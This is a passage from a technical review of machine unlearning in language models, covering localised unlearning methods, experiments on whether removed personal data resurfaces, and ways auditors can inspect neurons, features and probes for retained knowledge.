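Ordinary training did not reliably produce neurons that researchers could delete cleanly, as the repeated stories showed. Assigning neurons during training came much closer, usually with a small loss of general ability. With Memorization Sinks, the loss was larger in smaller models, which have less capacity to spare. The Wikipedia model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. The comparison could miss a small loss, because both models scored barely above guessing on one of the four. None of the tests of assigned neurons used models close in size to the leading ones.

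Developers also have to decide before training what they may later want to remove. If a model has separate sinks for each article, they can remove an article but cannot readily remove everything about a person mentioned in thousands of articles. Ghosal and colleagues describe handling removal requests that do not match a predefined source as an open problem.

Facts that appear in many documents are even harder to remove. If thousands of articles state that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the shared neurons learn it, and switching off one article's sinks leaves it in place. This suits a publisher who withdraws an article, but not someone who wants the fact removed. Labelling a whole topic covers more of the documents, but removing that topic can harm the network's knowledge of related subjects, as removing biology did with medicine and chemistry. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted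 and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

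## Unlearning personal data whose location is known

Most developers never assign personal data to particular weights, so when someone asks them to delete it, it could be stored anywhere in the finished model. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure. Retraining a large model without the data would be too expensive, so unlearning methods modify the existing model. In *SoK*, a survey of these methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing information and suppressing it, which only stops the model from revealing it. They add that many methods designed to remove information may only suppress it. Suppressed information can resurface after unlearning seemed to have removed it.

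Localised unlearning changes only the weights that store the data, on the assumption that this makes removal work better. Two studies of this assumption seem to contradict each other. One found that unlearning in randomly chosen neurons works as well as unlearning in the neurons that store the data. The other found that targeting the layers used to look up a fact makes removal much more durable.

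### Training a model to forget

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the data to forget. It can quickly ruin the model, because the loss it increases has no upper limit. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on data that the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also reduces the pressure as the model forgets. In SimNPO, a simpler version, each answer gets the weight

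w = 2q^β / (1 + q^β),

where q is the typical probability that the model gives to each token of the answer and β is a constant. (The formula leaves out an optional margin.) With β = 10, the weight is 0.95 when q is 0.99, but only 0.002 when q is 0.5.

None of these objectives specifies which weights should change. Localised unlearning adds that restriction by freezing all weights outside a chosen region.

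### Random neurons do as well as the right ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They tried to remove 10% of the answers from two models and keep the rest, while changing only 10% of the MLP neurons' value vectors. They compared vectors chosen by three localisation methods with vectors chosen at random.

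Any unlearning method can remove more data if it also does more damage to the model, so measuring at only one point during unlearning can mislead. Lee and colleagues tracked forgetting and retention throughout unlearning and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better.

| Vectors chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Size of activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
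| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The localisation methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons. To exclude this, the researchers decided in advance where the answers would go:

1. They trained all of a model's weights on the answers to keep.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the answers to forget.
3. They unlearned these answers either in the same vectors or in a different random 10%.

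Even then, the right location gave no clear advantage. The researchers ran four unlearning methods on two models with two measures of success, and none of the 16 differences was close to significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others. They also trained each region directly to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the answers, and the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones.

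As with editing, unlearning can offset a stored association from another place in the network without removing it. Suppose one neuron stores a phone number by adding 1 to its score. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to 0, or it can train another neuron to contribute −1. The outputs are identical, but in the second case the model still stores the number. If later changes to the model weaken the second neuron's contribution to −0.4, the number's score rises to 0.6. Lee and colleagues did not test whether unlearned data resurfaces, so their results cannot show whether the data was removed or only offset.

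Both regions were random samples from the whole model, with about the same mix of layers, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the choice of layer matters.

### Aiming at the fact-lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested the choice of layer. They used the athletes and sports from the Pythia study with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. As in that study, they trained a classifier after each layer to identify the sport, and they treated the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest as the fact-lookup layers. For comparison, they used causal tracing and related methods to choose the parts with the largest effect on the model's output, and kept the number of trainable weights the same.

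They then trained the chosen parts so that the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes but kept other facts and its general language ability. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models edited in the fact-lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. After further training, models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited in the fact-lookup layers. The researchers measured this recovery on athletes who did not appear in the further training, so the models had not simply relearned those sports.

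Their explanation is that causal tracing tends to select the parts of the model that turn a recalled sport into an answer. Changing those parts blocks one route to the sport but leaves other routes open. The classifiers' results support this, since they could still identify the original sport of nearly every edited athlete from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues' evidence on resurfacing comes from only one of their tasks. With facts from CounterFact, the dataset built for testing ROME, almost nothing resurfaced, whichever parts of the models they had edited. They also had no independent way to check where the three models store the sports. Their results are still compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because an edit can be more durable even if its balance of forgetting and damage is ordinary.

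### Writing 1,200 invented people into chosen weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested for resurfacing in models where they knew the location of the data. They divided 1,200 invented people from a collection of synthetic personal data into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights. No group received weights from the input embeddings, the normalisation layers or the last two blocks.

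The team continued training two existing models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. They masked gradients so that text about a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the data well enough to be useful. With 5%, both did, though models trained without masks memorised more.

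The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each kind, the researchers selected 200 people whose data the model could recall, half to forget and half to keep. The two halves always came from different groups and involved different kinds of data, because some methods had failed in early trials when both halves involved the same kind.

To measure precision, the researchers score each weight by how much unlearning changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the groups to forget scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. Suppose unlearning changes two weights in those groups by 0.9 and 0.4, and three weights outside them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight inside the groups changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers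 also tried other scores, such as how far unlearning reversed the changes made when the model learned the data, and reported whichever score gave each method the highest precision.

They compared OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the weights of the groups to forget, with three other methods. AlphaEdit is the editor that protects the keys of other facts, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO can change any weight. The table shows the results for email addresses. The last column gives the percentage-point change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

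| Model | Method | Precision | Forgotten answers: tokens still right | Kept answers: tokens right | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
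| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

SimNPO was the most precise of the ordinary methods, but its precision of 0.515 was barely better than chance. Its precision rose to 0.519 when the researchers counted all six groups as the target, so it must also have favoured the weights of people whose data it was supposed to keep. In the larger model, it also severely damaged general knowledge.

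After unlearning with MemFlex, the 7B model's probability of giving a complete answer that it was meant to keep fell to about zero, compared with 99.9% with OracleGrad. The two methods appear to match because the right token still ranked first at every step of those answers with MemFlex.

### When the data resurfaced

Boglioni and colleagues then tested how many of the 100 people had data that resurfaced after further training. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many email addresses recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad left the fewest. The team takes this as a sign that precise methods erase data while imprecise ones only hide it.

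Results for the other fields make that conclusion less secure. For numerical data, OracleGrad's advantage disappeared, and SimNPO was just as resistant to resurfacing despite its near-chance precision. After unlearning with MemFlex, whose precision was exactly 0.500, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. Durable removal therefore does not always require precision. In Stable Diffusion, too, retraining the whole network left few memorised pictures recoverable. The fields may differ because an email address often resembles its owner's name, so a model may be able to rebuild it from little remaining information, while a licence number offers much less to guess from.

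Models treated with SimNPO and with OracleGrad leaked the driver's licence data of exactly the same people, which suggests that some data is hard to remove by any method. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues also find that some items remain after a procedure that reliably erases others. They attribute this partly to the pathways through which a model produces each item, and propose a way to estimate beforehand how hard an item will be to erase.

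The email result also lacks the comparison that made the work of Lee and colleagues informative. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it may change, and in using the known location. Applying gradient difference to a random set of weights of the same size would have isolated the effect of using the known location.

### A known place that runs through every neuron

LACUNA stores each group of personal data in a known set of weights, but not in dedicated neurons. Each set contains 5% of the available weights, or roughly 300 million in the 7B model. The researchers drew these weights one by one, so they are scattered through the whole network. A neuron's value vector in the 7B model has 4,096 weights, and about 205 of them belong to each group. Practically every neuron therefore helps to store data from all six groups, and ordinary text has shaped the same weights.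 The data is distributed across neurons, but OracleGrad's success shows that someone with a list of the right weights can still remove it selectively. The team also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorised the data about equally well.

The data's location also resulted from the training method. A model that learns personal data in the ordinary way has no such list, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not store the data in a very localised way. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

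### Parts that move during training

Localisation describes a model before unlearning, but unlearning changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the description stays accurate. While fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they repeatedly identified the weight matrices and connections a task depended on. The important parts shifted a great deal in attention but much less in the MLPs, which they associate with knowledge.

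They then compared unlearning biology knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers, with unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. For each task, they updated all the weights, only the located parts, or the same number of random parts. They measured forgetting as one minus the accuracy on the task.

| Task to unlearn | Parts updated | Forgetting | Accuracy on other questions |
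|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biology, the located parts beat the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on other questions. For induction, the advantages were only 0.3 and 0.8. This fits Guo and colleagues' success in editing facts in MLP layers. But Lee and colleagues also worked with facts in MLP layers and found no advantage, so movement cannot be the whole explanation. The differences in the table are also small, and whole weight matrices are a coarse unit for locating one person's data.

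### Overlap with what the model should keep

A better explanation for the similar side effects of unlearning at right and wrong locations may be that the damage depends mostly on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the rest. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. The masking was only meant to make the models represent biology more separately from other topics, so the researchers did not delete the neurons assigned to biology. They measured the final layer's activations and confirmed that more masking increased this separation.

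They then unlearned biology with three standard methods, none of which used any information about the masking. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the right token had fallen by about a third. With two of the methods, the models with the least overlap had lost only about a quarter as much performance on other topics as the model trained without masking. With the third, the drop was smaller by a factor of 1.3, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

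Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the result could plausibly explain the tie in the TOFU experiment. The answers to forget and to keep all concerned invented authors and had the same format, so they probably overlapped heavily wherever the unlearning took place. In LACUNA, AlphaEdit likewise could not separate the data to forget from the data to keep, because the questions produced similar activations.

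### Where data is stored and where to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the place that stores a fact is also the best place to remove it. They wrote invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or small add-on matrices (LoRA). A localisation score identified the right set of weights almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision measure. They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts through each set, and judged the results by forgetting minus damage. The set that stored the fact gave the better result for only 17 of the 36.

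That figure is close to chance largely because unlearning through the add-on matrices worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If each set of weights stored half the facts, a set that works better for nearly all of them will match the storage location about half the time. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of weight was easier to unlearn through, regardless of where the fact was stored. This refutes the rule that one should always intervene where the data is, but it is little help in choosing among ordinary neurons.

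For that choice, Qian and colleagues propose to rank neurons by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / (size of unspecific change + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has a predicted forgetting of 5 and a predicted damage of 4, while another has 3 and 1. If the unspecific change is 1 for both, they score about 1 and 2. The second is the better choice, even though the first has the stronger link to the data. On LACUNA's 7B model, a method based on this score had a better average than three competing selection methods under NPO, and also under SimNPO. Under gradient difference several competitors did better, and the ranking changed with the random seed.

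Their comparisons also show that choosing neurons carefully helps more on some datasets than on others. On questions derived from TOFU, a random choice beat seven of the nine other existing selection methods, much as Lee and colleagues had found. On LACUNA, it came ninth of ten under NPO and last under SimNPO. The better methods cannot have done better there by finding the assigned weights, because they selected whole value vectors, and about 15% of every vector belongs to the groups to forget. Their advantage must come from something else, such as how strongly the selected neurons affect the answers or how much of the data each had learned.

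## Auditing what a network knows from its neurons

An auditor may want to know whether a model holds a particular association, such as a private address, or still holds something its developer tried to remove. The auditor can ask the model, but a model that doesn't answer may still hold the information. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes some unlearning methods that only filter prompts or answers and leave the weights unchanged. An auditor with access to the weights can also look inside the network, and how much this reveals depends on how the network stores the association.

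### Value vectors that stand for a concept

If a neuron writes recognisable content, an auditor can read that content from the neuron's value vector without asking the model any questions. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, for value vectors that each stand for one concrete concept. They call these concept vectors, and use the broader term "parametric knowledge traces" for weights closely tied to a piece of knowledge. Each model has 352,256 value vectors.

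The researchers scored the vocabulary tokens for each vector, as Geva and colleagues had done, and dropped 30% of the vectors in each layer based on their average scores. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one specialised topic, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand. One vector in layer 20 of the LLaMA model promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand", so they took it to represent Harry Potter. Others represented Netflix, UFOs and the Olympic Games.

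The tokens show what a vector would write, but not whether the model relies on it. To test this, the team added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model ten questions about its concept, and questions about five other concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the others. This step removed 25 of 130 candidates in the LLaMA model and 65 of 245 in OLMo, all of which had convincing lists of tokens, and left 285 concept vectors across the two models.

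An auditor needs to find the vector for a given concept, but the search starts with vectors and identifies what they stand for. Hong and colleagues suggest listing keywords for the concept and picking the vector that promotes them most. That could work for Harry Potter but is unlikely to work for a phone number, because its digits also appear in other phone numbers.

### What unlearning changed and left alone

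The team then applied standard unlearning methods to each concept and compared its vector before and after. They also used BLEU to score how closely the wording of the model's answers matched that of its original ones, with 1 meaning identical. Their own baseline, Needle, damages only the concept vector. The token counts below are approximate conversions of their overlap scores.

| Model | Method | Top tokens kept, of 200 | Match with original answers: concept | Match with original answers: other concepts |
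|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Gradient difference | 199 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | NPO | 198 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | MEMIT | 179 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Needle | 22 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-7B | Gradient difference | 197 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-7B | NPO | 196 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-7B | MEMIT | 149 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-7B | Needle | 9 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Gradient difference and NPO drastically changed the answers about the target concept but barely changed the concept vectors. They also changed answers about other concepts, in one case more than those about the target, so much of their apparent success is general disruption. MEMIT, which edits MLP weights directly, changed the vectors more.

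Unlearning could leave a value vector unchanged but stop its neuron from activating, so that the model no longer uses the knowledge stored there. To check for this, the team measured the neurons' activations on questions about ten concepts in the LLaMA model. The average activation was 2.50 before unlearning and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference, so the neurons were still adding their value vectors almost as strongly as before. Prompts designed to get around unlearning mostly raised these activations. This supports the researchers' view that the unlearning methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

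Needle's low token counts are expected, since it damages the vector that the test inspects. Its effect on the answers also partly reflects how the vectors were selected, because the researchers kept only those for which noise had this effect. But Needle also changed how the models continued Wikipedia passages about the concept, and the researchers had not used this test to select vectors. The match with the original continuations was 0.62 in the LLaMA model and 0.32 in OLMo. Damaging a random vector left the answers almost unchanged.

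Much of the wording survived, so the rest of the network must also hold information about these concepts. Hong and colleagues therefore treat a changed concept vector as necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) adds a precision check that compares the changes an update makes around the removed concept with those around closely related concepts.

### Features for known and unknown entities

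A signal that works for any name would spare the auditor a separate search for each one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals among the sparse autoencoder features of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

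separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

A feature active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two shares. To find a general signal, the team chose the feature with the best score in its weakest category. They then reversed the subtraction and repeated the search to find a feature for unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

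Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. This happens partly because attention heads that normally copy facts about the entity to the end of the prompt attend less to its name. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

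These experiments show how a model can appear not to know facts that it still stores. An unlearning method that only activated the "unknown" feature would make the model refuse convincingly without removing any facts. The "known" feature is useful for screening a long list of names, but it responds to familiar entities of all kinds and does not show which facts the model stores about them. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts wrong answers. When a wrong answer and a right answer were paired at random, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, which is too unreliable to judge a single answer.

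The absence of a feature is harder to interpret. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares how well autoencoder features and an ordinary linear classifier recognise classes of images. The classifier scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect, while the best combinations of features from two types of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had more help from labels, but the features missed information that was easy to read from the activations. *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought of than to checking for one named in advance. An auditor looking for one person's address is checking for something named in advance.

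### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Classifiers of this kind, called probes, can also help measure how much a model knows that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. For external knowledge, the scores are based on the model's output probabilities. For internal knowledge, they are based on its intermediate activations, here through a linear probe trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. When internal knowledge exceeds every external measure by a significant margin, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

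One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answers "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of giving it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
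| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of giving each answer is higher for the right one in three of these pairs, so knowledge by that measure is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives 5/8, and the probe gives 8/8.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe found more knowledge than any external measure for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

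Some of the gap may exist because the probe was trained and the external measures were not. A probe could also learn shortcuts, such as matching a product to a maker that shares part of its name, which would help with Volvo. But the 9% is still a reason for caution about auditing by asking questions, because an auditor can collect even 1,000 answers and miss something detectable in the activations.

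### What a pass and a failure are worth

An audit that tests single neurons can miss most well-known entities. In Yona and colleagues' study of entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of 200 such entities had a neuron that passed the ablation test, and 74 of these also passed the injection test with that neuron alone. An audit that required both tests would confirm 37% of the entities. In Llama-3.1-8B, it would confirm only 5 of 200 (2.5%), even if it injected up to five neurons.

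Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the model does or does not know an entity, and that 2% of unknown entities would pass by accident. Nobody has measured this error rate, but 2% is close to the share of questions that the model answered correctly after an injection of the wrong entity's cell. The chance that the model knows the entity is then:

| Model | Known entities that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
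|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 95% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 56% | 50% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a pass raises the probability that the model knows the facts from 50% to near certainty, while a failure lowers it only to 39%. A failure is weak evidence because the model may reach the same facts through other neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a failure provides almost no evidence, and even a pass is weak evidence because real passes are hardly more common than accidental ones.

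The 37% probably understates how well the check works for facts the model can recall. Even with the name in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than half of the questions for the 131 entities, so some failures may be due to missing facts rather than a missing neuron.

A bigger problem for audits after unlearning is that both tests rely on the model's answers. Reversing a neuron cannot reduce recall that unlearning has already blocked, and injecting it may not restore that recall, so an intact neuron could fail both tests. Concept vectors and probes don't depend on the final answer, although they can also miss knowledge.

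### Auditing dedicated and distributed storage

If a model stores an association in dedicated neurons, an auditor can list them, silence each one to confirm its role, and then check that unlearning has changed them. Silencing is essential because comparing the neurons found by two methods only measures whether the methods agree, as Boglioni and colleagues point out. Silencing neurons in groups also matters because a second set may support the same fact, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

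When storage is distributed, the auditor has no short list of neurons to check and has to rely on the network's behaviour and on probes. Repeated questions can reveal an association, but rare leaks take many attempts to find. If a model gives an address with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, that chance is 18% after 200 attempts, the number Boglioni and colleagues used for each person, and reaches 95% after about 3,000.

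An auditor who already has the address can do better with a probe. They can mix it with 99 invented addresses and see whether the probe ranks the real one first, which would happen by luck only 1% of the time. The invented addresses must be equally plausible, so if the real one is an email address built from the person's name, they should be too.

Further training is a stronger test of whether unlearning has only suppressed the data. The new training data must leave out the target, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. A model that never saw the target should go through the same procedure, to show how often a lucky guess is mistaken for a leak.

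A comparison model also helps when auditors copy activations from one model to another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) measures how recoverable removed knowledge is this way, and treats a model trained only on the data to keep as the ideal result. *TULIP* (2026) identifies a problem with earlier experiments of this kind. If the receiving model has learned the fact, its own later layers may supply the answer, so a correct answer does not show that the copied activations contained the fact. Copying them into a model that never learned the fact avoids this problem.

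Unlearning can leave evidence. According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a simple classifier can detect from a model's answers that the model has undergone unlearning, even when the questions are unrelated to the removed data. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that tests on 258 models identified the removed examples with up to 99% accuracy. Such traces show that a developer targeted an example, without showing that the model can still produce it. They are useful to an auditor, but could expose the person who asked for the deletion.
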